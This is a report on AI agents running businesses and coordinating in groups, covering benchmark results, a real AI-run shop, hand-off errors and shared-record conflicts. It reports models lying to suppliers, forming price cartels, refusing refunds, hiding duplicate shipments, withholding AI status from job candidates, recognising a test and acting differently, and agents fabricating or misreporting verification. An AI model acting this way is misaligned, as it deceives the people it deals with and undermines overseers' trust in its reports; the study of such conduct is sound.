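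Newer models have stopped some of this behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared three models released by September with earlier ones, including Grok models from xAI. The balances below are averages for models running a vending machine alone, and the price agreements come from the competitive games.

| Model | Average final balance | Price agreements | Other conduct |
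|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined one in all six games | Invented bids from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | None; considered and rejected them about 30 times | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |

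The entry on invented bids comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This sensibly separates errors from deception, though it will miss lies that leave no such evidence.

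Opus 5.5 made statements that met the test for a lie more than once. It multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts. In another run, after its supplier refused a discount, it told a competing supplier that it already paid the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. The lie helped its score by getting it lower prices, so a loop that learns only from the score would favour more such lies. Grok 4.7 stored a lesson of this kind in its notes. When suppliers sent a shipment twice by mistake, it hid the fact and recorded doing so as a policy.

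Yet GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's larger model, had the best result, averaging $15,515, and Andon Labs never found it lying. The same target evidently leads some models to deceive but not others, and a company doesn't always have to accept worse results to get better conduct. It may have to pay more, though. A simulated year cost $810 in model fees with Astra, compared with $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

Models have become much better at making money, but their conduct has improved less steadily. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, against $10,537 for Grok 4.7, and the record balance has risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and earned less. Fable 5, a more powerful Claude model released soon afterwards, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with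 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5 later formed them in six out of six runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. A company that upgrades to a new model therefore can't assume that its agents will behave as well as they did with the old one.

A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, identified the test as Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. It interpreted a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it ranked twelfth. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers. But a model that treats everyone it deals with as part of an exam may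 behave better or worse in a real shop.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. One of the founders told Good Morning America that they wanted to see how models behave in situations they expect to become common (*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026). Ryan writes in the trade publication RetailWire that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a company credit card, a phone number, e-mail and access to the shop's security cameras. It chose the products, set the prices and hired the staff, who greet customers and restock the shelves.

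*On Running a Real Business*, a page written in the voice of the agent Luna, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art deals and changes to the staff schedule, all made without prior human approval. But Luna immediately reported a broken checkout tool to its "Board" because it couldn't work around the fault. An agent's description of its own conduct is weak evidence, but this is a reasonable division between what Luna decides alone and what it asks people about.

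Many of the early problems look like simple mistakes. KTVU reports that Luna made errors in employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. These included candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Buying unneeded stock doesn't increase profit, so the profit target can't explain these orders. Andon Labs also uses an agent to run a café in Stockholm. That agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove, according to Willison's (2026) post on *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded.

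The prices are harder to judge, because high prices could come from an agent that pursues profit too crudely or from one that doesn't know the market. Shop! Association, a retail trade body, lists a $28 mug, a $14 handful of pistachios and a $10 bar of soap, and says the shop had missed its profit goal at that early stage. The founders also made selling more difficult by leaving off the price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone receiver and ask Luna what things cost.

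Luna didn't tell job candidates that it was an AI if it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. This looks more like the result of a wrong goal, or pressure to reach it, than of incompetence. Withholding the fact served the immediate aim of filling the jobs, but candidates would reasonably want to know that their manager would be an AI.

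In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and first had to be reminded of it. The feedback loop failed because Luna had a suitable rule and plenty of evidence but didn't connect them until someone stepped in. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The company does benefit from the publicity, and a single shop can't show how much of its trouble comes from the agent without a human-run equivalent for comparison. But the shop does provide examples of mistakes that cost real money and affected a real employee, which no simulation can.

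## How work is divided among agents and how errors pass between them

A single agent ran Andon Market. A company that divides such work among several agents also has to decide which agent assigns tasks, which agents may contact each other, and which one combines the results. The agents then work through hand-offs, in which one agent passes a task to another with its instructions and context. An agent can do its own part well and still produce a bad result if the task, instructions or context it received was flawed.

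### One order, four arrangements

Suppose a hotel e-mails the catering wholesaler to order 80 cases of paper cups for Wednesday. The hotel asks for 5% off and says the cups must fit its dispensers. The warehouse has 50 suitable cases, so somebody has to buy 30 more.

An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents (its workers) and combines their results. The workers never contact one another. Here the orchestrator would ask the stock agent for a count and, at the same time, ask the pricing agent for a decision on the discount. After learning that 30 cases are missing, it would tell the purchasing agent to buy them and mention the dispensers. Finally, it would give the customer-service agent what it needs for the reply.

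The wholesaler is too small to need a hierarchy, which has orchestrators at more than one level. In a larger firm, a top orchestrator might pass the order to a supply lead, which handles stock and purchasing, and a sales lead, which handles pricing and customer service. The supply lead would report to the top orchestrator that 80 cases will be ready on Wednesday, but the report might omit that 30 of them come from a supplier the company has not used before.

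In a chain, each agent finishes its part and passes the order on. The customer-service agent tells the stock agent what the hotel wants, the stock agent reserves 50 cases and asks the purchasing agent for the rest, and the pricing agent sets the discount once it has the cost of the extra cases. This suits work in which each step needs the result of the previous one. But the purchasing agent will receive the condition about the dispensers only if both agents before it passed it on.

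A flat group has no orchestrator, and any agent can message any other. The purchasing agent can ask the customer-service agent directly which dispensers the hotel has. This avoids waiting for an intermediary, but no agent is responsible for the whole order. If the stock agent and the customer-service agent each request the missing 30 cases, the purchasing agent may buy 60.

Companies can also mix these arrangements. For example, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a software team in which a project manager assigned work through tickets and the programmers approved one another's code.

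### Why an orchestrator helps and where it fails

In a flat group of *n* agents, each agent can have a link to *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every link twice, once from each end, so the number of possible links is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

If one of the agents is an orchestrator and the others contact only that one, there are just *n* − 1 links.

| Agents | Possible links in a flat group | Links with one orchestrator |
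|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |

Increasing a flat group from 4 agents to 50 multiplies the number of possible links between them by about 204. The agents won't use all of these links, but a manager may later have to trace an instruction sent over any of them.

This arrangement is simple, but the orchestrator has to handle all the traffic. If each of 49 workers reports once an hour and the orchestrator needs two minutes per report, it has 98 minutes of work every hour, and its backlog grows by 38 minutes an hour. A hierarchy can reduce this load. With seven leads in charge of six workers each, there are still 50 agents and 49 links, but the top orchestrator gets only seven reports an hour, which take 14 minutes. However, each worker's result now passes through two summaries before it reaches the top.

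An orchestrator is also a single point of failure, so the whole system stops if it breaks down. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a public collection of failed runs, 58 of which came from Magentic-One, a system with an orchestrator and four workers. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's labels attributed 21 of these 25 failures to one of the workers. These cases show that an orchestrator's crash can easily be mistaken for a worker's error, but they don't show how often orchestrators crash, because the collection contains only failed runs.

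### When more agents help

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The models worked alone and in four kinds of group, for 260 combinations in all. Groups and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a group could not do better just by using more computation.

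The table gives average success rates for five sets of tasks. Agents in the flat group debated in rounds until they reached consensus. The "separate agents" had no contact with each other, and the software joined their outputs without comparing them.

| Task | One agent | Orchestrator and workers | Flat group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
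| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Routine business tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Step-by-step planning | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide because one agent could study the news while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, required steps in a fixed order. A single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A group split this work among a researcher, an inventory checker and a crafter, although only the crafter's work was necessary. The group spent much of its budget on messages.

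The sixth set consisted of command-line tasks. A single agent succeeded 34% of the time and separate agents did about as well, but groups with an orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. Across all tasks and kinds of group, adding agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

On the routine business tasks, which are closest to the wholesaler's work, the best group gained less than four percentage points. Groups also needed many more turns across the study, averaging 26 in a flat group and 28 with an orchestrator, compared with 7 for a single agent. For an ordinary order of cups, one agent with access to all the tools might therefore be the better choice.

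The most robust finding was that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, although the flat group did slightly better than a single agent on business tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models pass 45% on many more tasks. That weakens the case for splitting up work that one agent can already do, though companies may also start giving their agents harder work. A company willing to pay for more computing could get more from a group than these tests suggest, because each message between agents used up computing budget that an agent could have used on the task.

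Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, while the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Orchestrators did reduce some mistakes, such as overlooking a fact established earlier, which happened in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator and 24.1% when agents worked separately. On the web tasks, groups with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than groups with the reverse, so a company with a limited budget may get better results by spending it on the workers.

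Evidence on larger groups is thin. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents with two Google models, and groups using the weaker model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how token use changed as agents were added to software projects. Average use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, after which coordination used up the savings, but total use kept rising as agents were added.

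Neither study tested 50 agents on one task. A company with 50 agents will usually have most of them working on separate tasks, such as handling different orders. These limits may not apply there, because the agents need to exchange far less information than if they all worked on the same order.

### What a hand-off loses

The hotel's order can go wrong even if every agent is competent at its own job:

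- The orchestrator omits the dispensers from its instructions, so the purchasing agent buys cups that don't fit.
- The pricing agent grants 5% off if the hotel pays within 14 days, and a summary keeps the discount but drops the condition.
- Each agent assumes that another one has confirmed the delivery date.
- The purchasing agent writes that the supplier "should manage Wednesday". The next agent enters Wednesday as the delivery date, and the customer-service agent promises it to the hotel.

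*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a research survey, gives a similar list that also includes the capability gap, where the receiving agent can't do what the sender asks.

Small risks add up along a chain. If each hand-off preserves a condition with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the condition survives four hand-offs with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, and ten with probability of about 0.60. A real chain can do better if later agents notice something is missing.

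Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured the losses and the corrections in a simulated sales process. In a meeting, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. Agents then summarised the meeting, updated the customer database, prepared a forecast and wrote to the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the final e-mail misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

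The error usually developed in two stages. The first summary misstated the approval in only 3 of 146 cases, but in 137 it misrepresented the standing of the information, such as whether a remark was one person's view or a settled fact. The database entry then misstated the approval in 43 of 150 cases, most often in its status field. Such a field may have no option for "one manager likes the idea". A company could add one, or require a link to the committee's decision before any agent can enter "approved".

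Later agents repaired many of these errors, and in 60 of the 96 cases where wrong information appeared during a hand-off, it never reached the customer. Results varied widely by model, from one bad e-mail in 15 runs with Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 with DeepSeek V3.2. Hand-off errors were also hard to eliminate. After Ma and colleagues had software agents diagnose and redesign the process, the error still occurred in 3 of 20 new runs, whereas similar repairs to four other simulated processes left no targeted failures in 20 runs of each.

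Another of their simulations shows how a check can be missed when no agent takes responsibility for it. A relay agent passed users' questions to a specialist agent that could read restricted records. The specialist could have asked what the user was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. The relay forwarded almost everything the specialist disclosed, and restricted information reached an unauthorised user in 70 of the runs.

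Errors can also arise when work is assigned, before any agent starts on it. When agents had to choose a reviewer for a contract, they passed over the one with access to the necessary company policy in 149 of 240 runs, often for a reviewer that sounded more confident. Removing the time pressure helped most. An orchestrator that picks workers by their self-described abilities has the same weakness.

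In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that answered never received the real question. In another 25, the trouble began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a look-up it had never performed. Other agents usually had a chance to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against it before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

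Storing the source of every claim would let the next agent tell a supplier's written confirmation from a colleague's guess. It would not recover conditions that the sender left out. These can include ethical limits, which Shen and colleagues found that agents dropped when they worked on narrow parts of a task.

### From categories of failure to their causes

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the classification that most later studies build on. They began with seven popular systems, more than 200 tasks and six expert annotators, and the final version covers 1,642 traces, the stored records of what agents received, wrote and did. They sorted the failures into 14 types under three headings:

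- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys the task's specification or doesn't know when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents:** for example, an agent fails to ask for clarification or the group drifts off its task.
- **Verification:** for example, the group stops too early or a checker approves a wrong result.

Many of these runs used GPT-4o, a model several generations old, so the frequencies are a poor guide to current systems. The categories are still more useful, but they describe how a failure looks rather than where it began. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 failed runs "incorrect verification" and traced them to five origins, including wrong decisions (16 runs), fabrications (16) and corrupted hand-offs (6). A verifier has to check the source of a claim to catch a fabrication, but catching a corrupted hand-off means comparing it with the customer's original request.

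They also found that errors typically entered before a fifth of the run was over. A language model judged where each error began. In 59% of the runs where the two could be compared, its answer was within one step of the decisive mistake marked by human labellers. Some disagreement is natural, because the first wrong belief can precede the decisive mistake.

Automated labelling can miss many failures. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to search 1,828 traces for implicit failures, which are problems during a run that produce no explicit error. Two people checked 45 of those traces and found 21 more failures in 11 of them. The evidence is also skewed towards runs that ended badly. For instance, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) draws its categories only from discussions that reached a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same lapses occur in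 successful ones.

Some failures appear to be tied to how the agents are arranged. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which a chain of agents turned weak evidence into a confident probability because later agents never checked the earlier agents' findings. In another case, agents in a flat group criticised each other's forecasts and persuaded a correct minority to change its view, so a flat group can lose a right answer even when every message is passed on accurately.

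### Damaging messages on purpose

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted messages between agents to study the effects. Their software intercepted messages and could delay them, lose them, replace them with old ones, alter their meaning or remove parts of them. The researchers made more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, including shop administration, software repair and simulated office work, using three models and three arrangements of agents.

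Eighty percent of the runs that received a fault ended in failure. Among 8,335 failures with complete records of detection, 20.7% were silent, meaning that the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. Lost messages at the final hand-off never caused a silent failure, because the next agent had nothing to work on. But when a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent. For example, if the purchasing agent's message about the 30 cases never arrives, the order stalls and somebody may ask why, but the order goes through if the message is only missing the line about the dispensers.

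When messages were damaged, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of its tasks, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. The "flat" arrangement was the same chain, from a planner to a worker to a verifier to a final decision-maker, with one extra link that took the worker's evidence straight to the decision-maker. It had only four of the six possible links between its roles, so companies can't conclude from these results that they should let all their agents talk to each other. The "hierarchy" was smaller, with one supervisor and one worker.

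The position of the faults explains most of the gap. Five of the six faults in the main test hit the worker's final hand-off, which the extra link bypasses. When that hand-off was lost, the flat arrangement's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the advantage was less than one point. When Zhou and colleagues damaged every path that carried the evidence, the flat arrangement failed in all 18 runs.

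The 3% success rate for chains comes from runs with faults inserted at critical points, so it isn't a realistic rate for chains in general. Some tasks also required the right evidence, so a run with a correct answer could still count as a failure. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a second path helps when it avoids the fault. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

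The extra link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of runs with it and 17.6% of runs in the plain chain. It prevented so many of the obvious failures that more than half of the remaining failures were silent. A manager who saw the overall failure rate fall might reasonably relax, even though the errors hardest to notice would be almost as common as before.

Different faults also need different remedies. For lost messages, Zhou and colleagues had the software resend the request and suppress duplicates, so that a repeated order for 30 cases would not become an order for 60. Resending a corrupted message did not help, because the copy contained the same error. For incomplete or altered messages, the receiving agent instead checked whether it had all the evidence it needed and, if not, fetched the evidence again from the source. In the main test of these protections, using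 both raised success to 100% under all five kinds of fault, though the runs covered only one family of tasks.

For the hotel's order, the purchasing agent should therefore reread the original e-mail before buying, and the customer-service agent should look up the delivery date rather than rely on another agent's summary. These checks work only if the record is correct, and another agent may be changing it as they read it.

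## What happens when agents change the same records

Two agents can each do their job correctly, lose no information in a hand-off, and still buy twice as much as the company needs. Suppose the wholesaler lets its stock agent send routine reorders directly to the usual supplier. The wholesaler has 20 cases of napkins left and none on order when a second supplier e-mails the purchasing agent to offer a discount.

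| Time | Stock agent | Purchasing agent | "On order" in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | Reads 20 left, none on order | | 0 |
| 9:00:10 | | Reads 20 left, none on order | 0 |
| 9:00:40 | Orders 100, writes "100 on order" | | 100 |
| 9:01:10 | | Orders 100, writes "100 on order" | 100 |

The wholesaler will receive 200 cases, but its database shows 100 on order, and neither agent got an error message. The purchasing agent made a stale read, meaning it acted on a value that had changed since it looked. Its entry then overwrote the stock agent's entry instead of adding to it, which is called a lost update. The second order was a duplicate action because the first had already met the need.

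A single agent can also duplicate an action. If a supplier's website stops responding just after accepting an order, the agent sees an error and may order again. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that such an error doesn't prove that the action failed. The wholesaler can put a unique number on every order, but this only helps if the supplier's system rejects a number it has already accepted.

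### Why slow reasoning makes collisions likelier

A record can also change between the time ordinary business software reads it and the time it writes to it, but that gap usually lasts only milliseconds. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an essay on the errors this causes, points out that an agent's gap lasts seconds to minutes because the agent reasons between reading and writing. Suppose other agents change a record at random times, once every ten minutes on average. The chance of a change is about 1 in 120,000 during a gap of five milliseconds and about 10% during a gap of one minute.

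Agents can also keep using a value after the record has changed. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that a value stays in an agent's context until the agent rereads the record or is notified of a change. An agent that reads a stock count at 9:00 may still be relying on it at 9:30.

Lyu and colleagues recorded an error of this kind on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. A second had to set up a test copy of one of those services, matching the version in use. The first agent listed the services before the test copy existed, and the second read the version before the repair. Both reported success, but the test copy was running the faulty version and would have received real traffic at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with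 the right version.

A more careful agent might have caught the error, because the first agent's closing check listed the test copy and the agent dismissed it as outside its task. Lyu and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that no stronger model would have acted differently. Their reason is that every step was correct when the agent took it. Still, a final check can't catch a change made after it.

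There is little evidence on how often this happens in companies. Cemri and colleagues classed 36.9% of the failures they studied as misalignment between agents, and Yang and colleagues attribute these to stale reads and inconsistent records. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) interprets the same classification as mostly covering lapses in reasoning and coordination, and adds that current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same records. Khan's interpretation seems more accurate, since the classification includes failures to ask for clarification, which are not stale reads. Khan reproduced a silent lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, but had no data from working systems to show how common such errors are.

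### Locks

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a record until it has finished. If the stock agent locks the napkin record at 9:00:00, the purchasing agent can't read it until 9:00:40, when the record shows 100 cases already on order. The disadvantage is that other agents have to wait. If six agents request the record at once and each needs it for 40 seconds, the last one waits 200 seconds.

Locks can also stop work altogether. Suppose the stock agent has locked the stock record and needs the price record, while the pricing agent has locked the price record and needs the stock record. Neither can continue, a situation called a deadlock. To end it, the software has to pick one agent, reverse its work and restart it.

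Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried having agents lock the shared file in which they claimed tasks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that agents held locks for too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without taking one. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents achieved only about as much as two or three. A company can prevent unreleased locks by having ordinary software take and release them, but the agents will still have to wait their turn.

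### One owner for each record

Alternatively, a company can let only one agent change each kind of record. If only the purchasing agent may place orders, the stock agent has to send it a request, and the purchasing agent can weigh that request against the discount. All orders then go through one queue, and if the company runs several copies of the purchasing agent to shorten the queue, the problem returns. Somebody also has to decide in advance which agent may change which records, which is difficult when agents plan as they go.

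Letting only one agent change each record prevents lost updates, but agents can still read stale data. The two agents on the servers never changed the same service, because one repaired existing services and the other only created a new one.

After giving up on locks, Cursor adopted a form of ownership in which planning agents assigned tasks and workers completed them without contacting one another. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of agents work on one project. This is a company's account of its own system, without a controlled comparison, but few others have described running so many agents on shared work.

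### Version checks before writing

A version check lets agents read a record freely but rejects changes based on an outdated version. Every record has a version number that rises with each change. Suppose the napkin record is at version 7 when both agents read it, and the stock agent's entry then makes it version 8. When the purchasing agent tries to save a change based on version 7, the software rejects it. The agent then reads the record again, finds 100 cases on order, and can drop its own order.

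This works only if each agent records an order before placing it. In the example, each agent ordered first and updated the database afterwards, so the check would have refused the purchasing agent's entry only after the supplier had received its order. Each agent should instead write "100 on order, unconfirmed" first and contact the supplier only once the software has accepted that entry.

In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) extended the check beyond the record an agent wants to change to the other records it has read. The S-Bus software sits between agents and their shared records, logs which version of each record an agent fetches, and rejects the agent's next write if any of those records has changed since. In one test, four agents planned a data system together, each writing one part and reading all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes relied on outdated information, compared with 0 of 638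 with it. The rate without the check was high because the test had all four agents working at once. Khan did not measure whether the outdated writes led to worse plans.

In a heavier test, S-Bus and two widely used databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, together rejected 427,308 conflicting writes and allowed no corrupted ones. A company may therefore already have software that can do much of this job. The main advantage of S-Bus is that agents don't have to declare what they have read.

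But S-Bus can't log everything an agent relies on. Only 26.1% of the agents' references to records came with a fresh look-up in the same step, and the rest drew on earlier parts of the conversation. S-Bus stores earlier look-ups for a whole session, which covers many of these references. Even so, Khan estimates it covers less than 70% of the records agents use.

Refused writes also become more common as agents are added. When 4 agents wrote to the same record, 65% of their attempts conflicted, and with 16 agents 85.6% did. If attempts are independent, each of the 16 agents has about a 54% chance of succeeding within five attempts (1 − 0.856⁵) and needs 20 attempts to reach 95%. Each failed attempt can waste a minute of reasoning.

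A version check doesn't settle disagreements between agents either. In 180 trials, four agents revised a shared record, such as an investment plan. A language model judged the result contradictory in all 90 trials with the check and in 77 of the 90 without it. The check let more agents save their changes, so one agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%. A company whose agents share a plan like this needs to put one agent or person in charge of it.

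### Separate copies merged later

Agents can avoid interfering with each other while they work if each has its own copy of the records. Yang and colleagues cite a programming test in which agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% for agents in a shared workspace and 57.2% for a single agent.

The difficulties come when somebody has to combine the copies. Software that compares text line by line can detect two edits to the same line, but it can't detect that one agent has promised a customer goods that another has taken off sale. A language model might detect this, but it is slower and less consistent. In Khan's test of 45 pairs of conflicting edits, merging them with GPT-4o-mini took a median of 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for refusing one edit and trying again. When the model merged the same pair twice, the wording differed substantially in two-thirds of cases.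 Newer models may be more consistent.

Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that Cursor at first had one agent combine the other agents' work, but that agent became a bottleneck when there were hundreds of workers. The company removed it and accepted a small, steady rate of errors for other agents to fix later. This is reasonable for an unreleased program, but the wholesaler can't fix an order after the lorry has arrived. It also can't copy its warehouse, so two agents working from separate copies of the stock record could both sell the same last 20 cases.

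### Undoing a step

If a collision does happen, the company may be able to reverse part of the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an established method called a saga, which divides a long task into small steps and gives each step a compensating action that undoes its effects. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the earlier ones. At the wholesaler, they might look like this:

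| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve 50 cases | Release them | A customer who bought elsewhere in the meantime |
| Change a price | Restore the old price | Orders at the wrong price |
| Order goods | Cancel the order | A fee, or goods already on the road |
| E-mail a customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first message |
| Pay a supplier | Ask for a refund | The supplier may refuse |

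A compensating action is a new action, so it can fail or require permission that the agent lacks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that reversing one agent's steps is harder when other agents have acted since. For example, if the customer-service agent has already promised a hotel 30 of the 50 reserved cases, releasing all 50 breaks that promise.

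No software can unsend an e-mail or take back a payment on its own. *Cordon* (2026) therefore separates changes inside a system, which the software can undo, from effects outside it, which the software has to delay, audit or compensate for. The wholesaler could hold outgoing e-mails until the related records pass their version checks, though customers would then wait longer for answers. Research has given little attention to undoing agents' work. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 offered any way to roll it back.

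### Telling agents about a conflict

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, uses the agents' own judgement to avoid most of the waiting and restarting. Its software first puts the agents in order, say the stock agent first and the purchasing agent second. Both then work at the same time, and their changes normally take effect immediately. If the stock agent changes something that the purchasing agent has read, the software notifies the purchasing agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps it affects. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, the software reverses the later agent's change and applies both in the right order. Actions that it can't reverse, such as e-mails and payments, have to wait until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

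Lyu and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of office and server tasks, running each pair ten times. The speeds in the table are relative to running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Version checks, with a full restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run; 1.83 times the token cost |
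| CoAgent | 1.4× | An agent misjudged a notification in 5% of runs; 1.15 times the token cost |

With the faulty test copy, the second agent corrected the version 6.4 seconds after the repair that triggered its notification. Restarting the task took about 29 seconds.

The team chose the pairs so that they would conflict, so the 13% does not estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in normal work. Only two agents ran at a time. CoAgent also needs a description of what every tool reads and changes. The overhead of the older methods varies widely with the task and the model. In separate tests, Khan found that version checks added about 8% to token use on one set of tasks, while locks multiplied it by up to 1.6 with one model and up to 2.3 with another. Version checks are probably the better choice where conflicts are rare, since agents redo work only after a conflict.

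### When agents react to each other

Agents can disrupt each other even when every record is correct and up to date. Suppose the pricing agent cuts the price of paper cups and sales rise. The stock agent detects the higher sales but not the price cut, so it concludes that demand is growing and orders more cups. The warehouse fills up, and the pricing agent responds to the surplus by cutting the price again. Each agent has mistaken the effect of the other's action for a change in the market. A version check would not help, because neither agent used an outdated record.

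Lyu and colleagues give a minimal example of two agents that trigger each other forever. One has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*, so every change by one gives the other a reason to act. If both numbers start at 100 and the agents work one after the other, *x* becomes 50, *y* becomes 25 and the work is done. CoAgent gets the same result with both agents running at once, because its notifications go only from the earlier agent to the later one. A company that ran two web shops could create an endless loop by accident if it told each shop's pricing agent to undercut the other shop.

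Cursor had a related problem when it required every change to its program to be free of errors. Many agents would try to fix the same small mistake and, as Lin writes, "trample each other."

### How several agents can overcorrect a price

Suppose a case of cups should cost £50 but costs £40, so the gap *g* is £10. If *n* agents notice the gap at the same moment and each corrects a fraction *k* of it, together they change the price by *n* × *k* × *g*. The new gap is

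*g* − *nkg* = (1 − *nk*)*g*

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *nk*, so after *t* rounds it is (1 − *nk*)ᵗ times its original size. It shrinks only if 1 − *nk* lies between −1 and 1, which means that

0 < *nk* < 2

An agent that corrects 80% of the gap (*k* = 0.8) works well alone. With two such agents, the price overshoots but then settles, and with three it never settles. A negative gap in the table means the price is too high.

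| Round | One agent (gap × 0.2) | Two agents (gap × −0.6) | Three agents (gap × −1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £10.00 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 1 | £2.00 | −£6.00 | −£14.00 |
| 2 | £0.40 | £3.60 | £19.60 |
| 3 | £0.08 | −£2.16 | −£27.44 |

With three agents, the price goes from £40 to £64, then to £30.40, then to £77.44, although all of them know the right price.

The calculation assumes that the agents act at the same moment, share a fixed target, always correct the same fraction, and make changes that add up. If they take turns and read the new price each time, three agents leave only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of the gap after one round. The changes don't add up if each agent writes "£48" instead of "raise by £8", since all three then enter the same price and a lost update does no harm. A limit on each change, such as the pricing agent's 10%, would make the swings smaller but might not stop them.

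A single agent can overshoot in the same way if its information arrives late. If a price change takes three nights to appear in the data and the agent corrects 80% of the original gap each night, its corrections add up to 240% of what was needed before the first one appears.

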